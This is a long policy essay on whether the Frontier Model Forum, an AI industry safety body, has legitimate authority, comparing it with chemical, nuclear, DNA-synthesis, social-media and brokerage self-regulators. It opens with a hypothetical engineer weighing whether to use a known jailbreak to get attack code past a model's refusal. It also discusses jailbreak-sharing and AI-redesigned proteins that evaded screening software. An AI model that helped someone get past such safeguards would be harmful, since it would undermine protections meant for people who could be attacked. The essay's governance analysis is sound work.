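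Suppose the engineer knows a jailbreak that would get the attack code from a member's model. If the firms' rule is only good advice, the engineer can weigh it against what the utility needs. If the firms have authority, the engineer should not bypass the safeguard, even when the refusal is a mistake. Wide agreement among developers makes the rule better advice, but it does not by itself give the firms authority over an engineer who never joined their group.

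Accepting the provider's terms of use gives the engineer a reason to respect the provider's safeguard, but that reason would be just as strong if no other company had the same rule. It may even weaken as more companies adopt the rule, because consent means less when people have no real alternative. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about weak states, which can hardly be said to join the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would harm them so much.

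### Producers, experts, users and countries

Participation can be broad in at least four ways. It can include many producers, many kinds of expert, many affected users or many countries. People who argue that broad participation gives rules authority often confuse these, as if a long list of AI companies showed that users and other countries also had a say. Public facts are enough to give a rough score for each kind of breadth.

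| Kind of breadth | Who takes part in the Forum | Who is missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, among others | Fairly high in the United States, low worldwide |
| Expertise | Members' specialists, with outside experts as advisers or commenters | Outside experts with a vote | Medium |
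| Affected users | Organisations that send comments on the jailbreak scale | Any representative with a vote | Very low |
| Countries | The United States | Members from anywhere else | Very low |

The Forum had announced no new members by early December, and the absent developers seem to be outside for different reasons. xAI cooperates on safety elsewhere, as one of five large developers that, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate models before release. The Forum doesn't announce applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI ever asked to join. Mistral may not qualify, because the Forum expects members to publish guidelines on severe risks, and METR lists Mistral among the companies that have not published a safety framework.

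Chinese companies face a higher barrier. In testimony in June, Meserole treated the copying of American models by "foreign rivals" as a threat and named DeepSeek in a footnote as a company accused of it. The Future of Life Institute adds that leading Chinese firms face US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. The Forum could hardly send these companies new jailbreaks for American models while it regards foreign rivals as part of the threat. Withholding them may be a sound security judgement, but it means "industry consensus" in the Forum's documents is the consensus of six American companies.

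The Forum does best on expertise, especially in biology, where outside specialists helped inform its briefs. Outsiders seem to have had less influence on the jailbreak scale. Anthropic's head of public affairs credited the Forum's team and security experts from the member companies, and the announcement names no outside author. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which is a good way to check whether the scale works.

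The utility could send a comment on the scale by 21 December. In its announcement, the Forum says it will review comments "in consultation with our members" and incorporate relevant ones, but it doesn't promise to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any.

The lack of foreign members matters because people worldwide use these models. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, its order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). If officials start to rely on the Forum's scale in such cases, a rating method designed by American companies could help decide whether a bank in Nairobi keeps a tool it uses for defence.

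In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) describes a similar mismatch between states. The German central bank had authority from Germans to set interest rates, but its decisions could also put people out of work in France, where nobody had given it that authority.

### How five theories judge one restriction

Suppose the six members agree to all stop writing attack code for unvetted users whenever a jailbreak reaches the top level of the Forum's scale, until each has repaired its own models. The scale doesn't require this. The engineer, who has been getting such code from one of the more permissive members, loses access to it for three weeks.

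Scharpf distinguishes two sources of democratic legitimacy. A decision can gain authority through participation, when it expresses the preferences of the people it binds, or through results, when it serves their common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't. The six firms agreed to the suspension, so they can't complain about it, but the engineer had no part in the decision. The suspension could do better on results, since one firm achieves little by stopping alone if attackers can switch to another. However, Scharpf's test of results also includes protection against rulers who serve themselves, such as individual rights, independent courts and accountability to voters. Apart from the ordinary law, the engineer has no comparable protection against the six firms.

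Scharpf, who was writing about states, observed that private associations either have very limited power over their members or need the state's help. This is true of the Forum and its members. But the members don't need their customers to obey, because they can change the product.

Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds a third source, throughput, which is the quality of the process between participation and results. A good process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Good results can sometimes make up for little participation, and participation for poor results, but Schmidt doubts that the public would accept a good process as a substitute for either. A biased or incompetent process can discredit both. The Forum therefore can't make up for the absence of users by running an exemplary comment period. But if it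 let the company with the jailbroken model choose the rating, people could reasonably distrust the suspension even if it stopped an attack.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies that states create, such as the World Trade Organization, so it applies to the Forum only by analogy. They look for four things:

- the continuing consent of democratic states
- no persistent serious injustice, above all no violation of basic human rights
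- benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed
- conduct that roughly matches the institution's stated aims and procedures

The suspension violates no basic human right, but no democratic state has consented to it, and a public authority might be able to do the same job better. The Forum's record of keeping its promises is mixed. It promised an advisory board, but its description of its governance does not include one. It also says it has a mandate to build an information-sharing mechanism between industry, civil society and government, but its agreement covers only companies. These shortcomings are far milder than the corruption in the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

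Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to check an institution and to challenge whom it answers to. They point out that the World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, which doesn't guarantee the people affected by its rules a meaningful say. The Forum similarly answers to the companies that fund it and appoint its board. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, Buchanan and Keohane presume it is illegitimate.

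Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) examines private rule-makers that draw their authority from markets instead of the state. They use supply chains to reward companies that comply and put pressure on those that don't. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, certifies wood from responsibly managed forests. Some customers prefer certified wood because they believe in the Council's rules, and suppliers comply in order to sell to them.

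The Forum has no label, so customers can't recognise a product that follows its practices. Unlike the timber buyer, the engineer wants what the rule withholds. Banks and hospitals might prefer chatbots that can't write attack code, and their purchases could give the suspension some market authority. But if every leading developer adopts the suspension, buyers no longer have a choice, and their purchases no longer show approval.

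Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), examines who accepts a regulator and why. People may accept it because it serves their interests, because they think it is right, or because it seems inevitable. Regulators usually have several audiences, and winning over one can mean giving something up. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had to stop blacklisting countries in return for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund's help in enforcing those standards.

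The six firms might accept the suspension because none would lose customers to the others, and officials might accept it because it is quick. Security researchers could object to the secrecy, and most users wouldn't know that an agreement existed. Black also notes that people may accept a body in one role and reject it in another. One scholar Black cites accepts ICANN, which manages internet domain names, as a technical coordinator but not as a maker of broader policy. Similarly, someone could trust the Forum to rate a jailbreak but not to decide who can't have attack code.

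The theories diverge most when a rule does well in one respect and badly in another.

| Theory | The suspension stops an attack, but the firms keep it secret | The firms consult utilities and publish the evidence, but attackers just use another model |
|---|---|---|
| Scharpf | Strong on results, nothing from users' participation | Some participation, weak on results |
| Schmidt | Secrecy damages trust even in a good result | A good process can't make up for a useless rule |
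| Buchanan and Keohane | Presumed illegitimate, unless the emergency is grave enough | Open to correction, but hard to justify while it brings no benefit |
| Cashore | No market authority, because buyers can't see the rule | Some authority if buyers still choose firms that follow it |
| Black | The firms accept it, and users can't form a view | People who value fair procedure may accept it, and people who want results may not |

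Unlike the others, Black's answers describe who accepts the rule without settling whether the firms were entitled to make it.

### Acting without a vote

Now suppose the jailbreak gives people detailed help with a pathogen that could kill 100,000 people. Hardly anyone would want the six firms to wait for a vote before suspending the relevant answers. A public consultation could spread the jailbreak, and it would reach mainly the models' users, who have far less at stake than the people who might die. If the suspension lowered the chance of the attack by one in a thousand, it would save 100 lives on average, and few users could reasonably complain about losing some biology answers for three weeks.

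Buchanan and Keohane would accept an institution that falls short of their standard if there is no workable alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it seems able and willing to correct its faults. An emergency suspension could meet all three conditions. A permanent rule would be harder to justify this way, because there would be time to create an alternative, and the firms could correct their mistakes only if somebody discovered them.

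The defence also depends on how much the suspension lowers the chance of the attack, which the public can't check. If the reduction were only one in ten million, the suspension would save a hundredth of a life on average, and the lost research could easily matter more. The firms might sincerely describe a reduction that small in the same words as a much larger one. A year without an attack wouldn't show that the rule worked, because there might have been no attack even if the rule were useless. Firms that cite good results to justify acting without consent should therefore let outsiders check those results.

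Complete openness would be a mistake here. Buchanan and Keohane favour transparency partly because public discussion can correct the harm that transparency does, but discussion cannot undo the publication of a recipe for a virus. This justifies keeping dangerous details secret, but not withholding the proportion of harmless requests that a rule blocks. Firms can also let selected outsiders examine much of the sensitive material. For example, SecureBio's virology test, which the AI Safety Fund helped pay for, is available to regulators and academic researchers as well as to safety teams.

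The outsiders also need to be independent. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders whose interests don't overlap too much with those of the institution they examine. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum manages, gave grants to 12 recipients in its first round and 11 in its second. The grants have paid for useful research, but some of the people best qualified to criticise the firms' rules depend partly on the firms' money.

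### What changes when another developer joins

If Mistral joined the Forum and adopted a strict joint rule on biology, the Forum would gain its first European member, and the rule would cover a developer whose models refused only about a tenth of SecureBio's risky questions. That low refusal rate also makes Mistral a promising alternative for scientists whom the American companies wrongly refuse, and they would lose it. Lax developers gain the customers that stricter ones refuse, so the firms can't remove this incentive without also taking away those customers' alternatives, and users lose most when the last capable outsider joins.

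This objection applies only to some forms of membership. If Mistral joined only the exchange of jailbreaks and still decided for itself what to refuse, the scientist would keep the alternative, and Mistral might become harder to manipulate. Outside experts, users' representatives and foreign officials can also take part without reducing anyone's choice, because they don't sell chatbots. Of the four kinds of breadth, only adding producers can deprive users of an alternative, and people usually count producers when they call the Forum broad.

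For some rules, such as a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, that drawback hardly matters. Each additional developer that adopts such a rule makes an attack harder, provided the rule stays narrow and the firms follow it. Adding a developer does harm when the rule also covers ordinary work, the developer was one of the few remaining alternatives, and the people affected by mistaken refusals still have no say. Rules on attack code fall between these extremes, so it matters a great deal whether people like the engineer can help draft them and dispute refusals.

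The separate standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would have half as many developers as the Forum. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. If the new body gave small utilities a vote and published how often its rules block legitimate requests, it could still have a better claim to the engineer's cooperation than the Forum has now.

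## How earlier industry bodies of this kind performed

The Forum has existed for little more than three years and has not named any safeguard that a member changed because of it, so its own record is little guide to how it will perform. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities, DNA suppliers and social media companies have had similar bodies for longer, each set up after something frightened the public or embarrassed the industry. Scholars have studied the chemical and nuclear bodies most closely, and their verdicts on the two are nearly opposite.

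### Responsible Care: a code without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and by 1990 only 14% of the public viewed it favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms hurt careful ones too. In October 1989 the American trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

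The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes set no performance targets. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could choose by how much, and using less office paper might count. Each firm assessed itself once a year and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the first decade it never did.

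King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and branch of the industry.

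Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. This difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. There is therefore good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

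The comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. Members could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that had nothing to do with the programme. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still gives no figures for non-members in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), which lists a 39% fall in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017.

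King and Lenox blame opportunism. A firm could join for the good name without doing the work, and because every member had the same label, outsiders found it harder to identify the bad ones. From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers audited management systems, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions.

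One substantial piece of evidence favours the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification began. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second statistical method gave only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction.

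The programme may have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, so a manager has good reason to take a competitor's advice on preventing one. Cutting emissions that are already legal mostly costs money. If this explanation is right, sharing information works when members want the improvement for themselves, but a code without enforcement achieves much less when they don't.

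The programme helped the industry in another way. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how one chemical firm's accident affected the share prices of others. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 1.1% of their share price, compared with 0.3% before Bhopal. After the programme started, the loss was negligible. Members' accidents did less damage to the share prices of other firms, including those that had never joined. Barnett and King suspect that members had become better at talking to the public, whether or not their performance had improved.

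In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls Responsible Care a financial success but worries that such bodies "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". The same worry applies to the Forum. Invitations to testify and praise from officials show that people trust it. Share prices showed that investors trusted Responsible Care too, even though its members polluted no less than they would have without the programme.

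### The nuclear operators: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission investigating the accident told the industry to police its own standards of excellence, on top of stricter government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They understood that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from that idea and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

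INPO writes its rules as performance objectives and discourages plants from treating them as a checklist. Its inspections are much more demanding than anything in Responsible Care. The 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, describes teams of about 20 people who visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The teams spent two weeks on site and watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

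INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5, where a 5 meant shutting the plant down. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read out the grades privately to the utilities' chief executives, and any executive whose company had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

Poor grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could bring financial and regulatory consequences as well as embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, used the grades to set premiums and charged less for well-run sites. It also required plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever tried to leave. INPO could also take serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

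INPO used these connections at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems starting in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping at work. INPO sent more inspectors and wrote sharper letters, and its concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Even with a regulator's help, the most powerful of these bodies needed more than three years to get rid of bad management.

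Over three decades the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and its collective radiation accident rate fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison here, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so both bodies contributed to the improvement, in unknown proportions. INPO's inspections also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid.

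Critics object most to the secrecy. In 1985 a review the utilities had commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities refused. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued for INPO's reports and lost. INPO defends the secrecy by saying that plant staff speak more freely in private. That is plausible, but it means people living near a plant normally can't find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that the industry pays its own inspectors.

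### DNA suppliers: a common screen with gaps around it

In 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a short, modified piece of smallpox DNA online and had it delivered to a London address. The DNA was harmless, but the supplier hadn't checked what it was selling. Three years later, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to screen orders using a common method.

Members compare the sequence of every gene a customer orders with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. An expert decides whether each match matters, since harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with harmful ones. Members also check who the customer is, and they sell the most sensitive sequences only to people with a legitimate use and an institution to vouch for them. They keep records in case an investigator needs them. The consortium publishes this protocol, but not how often each member's screening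 fails. A company that breaks the protocol risks little beyond losing its membership.

The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The rest is outside the consortium, and a supplier that doesn't screen saves the cost of the experts. Governments have mostly offered guidance. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

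Outsiders have tested the screening, and the results are worrying. In an exercise made public in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The suppliers broke no law by selling fragments, and they might well have been more likely to refuse an undisguised order, but screening meant to stop bioterrorists has to work on disguised orders too.

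A second test went better. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so that the DNA looked unfamiliar but the protein might still work, then ran the results through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers told the software makers confidentially, and by the time the work appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the makers had improved the programs to catch about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did all of this on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

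This is the most encouraging precedent for the Forum's exchange of jailbreaks. Companies quietly told one another about a dangerous flaw, fixed most of it and then made the result public, which the Forum hasn't yet done. The 1918 influenza test also shows why outsiders should run their own tests, since a supplier could have followed the protocol in good faith and still shipped the fragments.

### Social media: shared fingerprints and "content cartels"

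After the Islamic State attacks in Europe in 2015 and 2016, governments pressed social media companies to remove terrorist propaganda faster. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database in December 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017.

The database contains hashes, which are fingerprints computed from an image or video. If Facebook removes a recruitment video, it can add the fingerprint, and YouTube's software can then recognise a copy as soon as somebody uploads it. The companies don't have to exchange the video itself, and some fingerprints still match after slight edits. GIFCT began with material linked to groups on a United Nations sanctions list and later widened the criteria. Each member decides whether to remove a match. GIFCT sets conditions for membership but doesn't inspect members' decisions to remove or keep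 a post.

In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to broadcast his murder of worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them as they were uploaded, and the member companies shared fingerprints for more than 800 versions. This shows that the system can work at enormous scale, but GIFCT has not published measurements of how many copies each company would have caught on its own, or how often the database leads companies to remove legitimate material.

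The main criticism takes its name from *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), in which the legal scholar Evelyn Douek uses the term for arrangements where platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Pressure to cooperate is understandable, because a video that one site removes soon turns up on another. But cooperation also spreads a few large companies' judgements across the internet. Small sites can't review everything, so they tend to rely on the database. Outsiders can't see what is in it, and a decision that looks like an industry standard may be one company's mistake that other sites have copied.

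Such mistakes are easy to make because the same clip of an execution can be propaganda on one page, news on another and evidence of a war crime in an archive. In 2017 YouTube's own filters took down many videos activists had posted to document the war in Syria. If a company adds the fingerprint of such a video to a shared database, several sites may remove the video at once, and none of the companies has to tell the activists why.

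The companies' best reply is that a match doesn't oblige any site to remove the content. A news site can keep a clip that Facebook removes, and a small site with two moderators gets protection it could never build itself. Douek doesn't want to abolish cooperation either, but argues for making it open and accountable. The companies' reply is convincing for a company with the staff to look at each match, but much less so for the small site, which will probably remove whatever the database flags.

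GIFCT has reformed more than the other three bodies did in their early years. After Christchurch, its founders turned it into an independent organisation with its own staff and an advisory committee of officials, academics and civil society groups. It commissioned a human rights assessment, published in 2021, and it reports how many fingerprints the database holds in each category. Members can flag a fingerprint they think is wrong. But users can't appeal to GIFCT, and independent researchers can't routinely check the entries against the original material. Douek's criticism that the database lacks outside scrutiny is weaker than it was in 2020 but still mostly correct.

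The Forum's test sets for dual-use prompts could spread one company's judgement in much the same way, but more widely. A faulty test set can affect answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, while a fingerprint blocks only copies of a single video.

### The five bodies side by side

| Body | Public backing | Inspection | Sanctions | Transparency | Room for non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
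| Responsible Care | Pollution law applies, but no regulator enforces the codes | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | High for emissions, because the law requires reports | Wide |
| INPO | Strong, from a regulator that can close plants | Peer teams every two years | Low grades before peers, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Low for the public, higher for the regulator | Almost none |
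| Gene synthesis consortium | Mostly voluntary guidance | No published inspections, occasional tests by outsiders | Loss of membership | Protocol public, members' failure rates not | Some, at about a fifth of capacity |
| GIFCT | Governments advise it and press its members | None of members' removal decisions | Loss of membership | Totals public, entries closed | Wide on paper, less for small sites that rely on the database |
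| Frontier Model Forum | Officials consult it, but none enforces its practices | None announced | None announced | Many briefs public, the sharing agreement and output documents not | Wide at present |

None of the five can fine its members under a power granted by law, as FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, can.

INPO has the best results and is the only one that combines expert inspection, serious penalties and a regulator with the power to act. Other writers identify similar features. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, attributes nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, a fragile public trust that all the utilities shared, and a constant threat of government action. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, reports that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial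 checks, and give members a place to negotiate new rules.

The National Commission adds two failures from industries that the government had left to manage their own risks. From 2004 American investment banks assessed their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission called "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. Electric utilities managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of it. Both cases fit the pattern, but the commission chose them as warnings, so they don't show how often voluntary schemes fail.

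Four cases can't show which feature makes an industry body effective. Treating each of the five features in the table as either present or absent gives 32 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four. INPO also had advantages that can't be designed into another body. Its members were regional utilities that hardly competed, ran similar reactors and had few secrets from one another. The results aren't comparable either, since researchers measured emissions and accidents in chemicals, shutdowns in nuclear power, and missed orders in DNA synthesis.

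Outside certification in Responsible Care was the only feature that researchers could observe being added to a scheme already in operation, and it made no detectable difference. So the cases moderately support the idea that a joint body needs real consequences to change costly behaviour, and they give some reason to doubt that an audit alone is enough.

### What this predicts for the Forum

The Forum most resembles the early Responsible Care on inspection and sanctions, though even that programme required a signed self-assessment every year. The Forum is also much smaller than INPO, which had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, while the Forum's revenue in its second full year was $3 million. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems while they are in use. It rates industry self-regulation, with the Forum as one of its examples, as the weakest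 of the four. That rating assumes that no independent body certifies the results, and the paper says a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

AI developers are also less dependent on one another's good conduct than nuclear utilities were. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation, which would give developers a reason to restrain each other. But Trout also describes a race for market share that discourages such restraint. When Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its rivals could sell to the customers it had cut off, whereas a utility had much less to gain, and a good deal to fear, when a neighbour's reactor closed.

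The Forum will most likely be useful where each member already wants what it offers. A developer that hears of a new jailbreak has its own reasons to fix it, just as a chemical company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion. Even this benefit may be modest, since large differences between members' safeguards persisted more than a year after they agreed to share jailbreaks. Where a practice loses a developer customers or delays a release, some members will probably endorse it but do little, judging by the chemical industry's record. The Forum may also improve the industry's reputation faster than its safety. King and Lenox could compare members' real performance with that of non-members because the law required both to report emissions. For AI, that comparison would have to come from tests that put the same questions to every developer's chatbot.

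The Forum should not simply be given INPO's powers, because some uses of them would restrict developers' customers as well as its members. INPO inspects how utilities run their reactors, which doesn't change the electricity their customers get. Similar powers over how developers prevent model theft or test new models would likewise bind mainly the Forum's members. But if the Forum graded developers on how reliably they refused requests for attack code, and insurers dropped those with low grades, the water utility's engineer would find it much harder to get a different answer from another developer.

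## Putting a joint body under outside control

Three of the Forum's members want a body that can do more than the Forum. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a self-regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In July, according to The Straits Times, Hassabis called on the United States to create a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release.

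OpenAI has confirmed that much. The name, timetable and tasks in later reports come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

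The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

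The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some of its members think CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources and want the Authority to add to CAISI's tests, but nobody has settled how the two would divide the work.

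Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, but that the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmark for that, so three companies could decide when a competitor needs evaluating. Some people in the industry fear this would keep competitors out. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

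The reports describe the Authority as more hands-on than the Forum, but do not specify whether it would replace the Forum, take over its workstreams or adopt its documents. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to respond to public worry.

### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

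The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the American public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

FINRA is a private organisation, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA files its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC must approve most substantial changes before they take effect. It normally has 45 days to act but can take up to 240. A broker who disputes a penalty can appeal to a FINRA committee whose members are mostly from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm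 before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
| Rules | Conduct of brokers | Testing, incident reports and auditors' qualifications |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Public supervision | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | None |
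| Appeals | Internal committee, SEC, then court | None reported |
| Money | Mostly fees from members | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

The Authority would therefore copy FINRA's rule-writing without the law that makes brokers join or the agency that can overrule FINRA. A developer that left could go on selling its chatbot. The government also has no power over AI releases equivalent to the SEC's. A June 2026 executive order gives agencies voluntary early access to the most cyber-capable models but no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

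Even a complete copy of FINRA would fit the Forum's rules poorly. FINRA mostly restrains brokers to protect their customers, whereas a hazard policy restrains a developer's customers to protect other people. FINRA also runs an arbitration service where investors can claim money from brokers. If the Authority copied only FINRA's appeals for member firms, a developer could contest a fine, but the engineer at the water utility still couldn't contest a refusal.

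Public supervision doesn't guarantee competence. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had missed warnings about financier Allen Stanford's fraud. But the SEC can at least reject a FINRA rule that harms the public, while nobody outside the AI companies could reject one of the Authority's rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the reports about the Authority, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI). The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Two Forum members, Microsoft and Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

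The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
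3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Forum does much the same work with a different group of companies.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves room for law later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, one of the executives who had opposed the public-private regulator, reportedly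 drafted this voluntary alternative.

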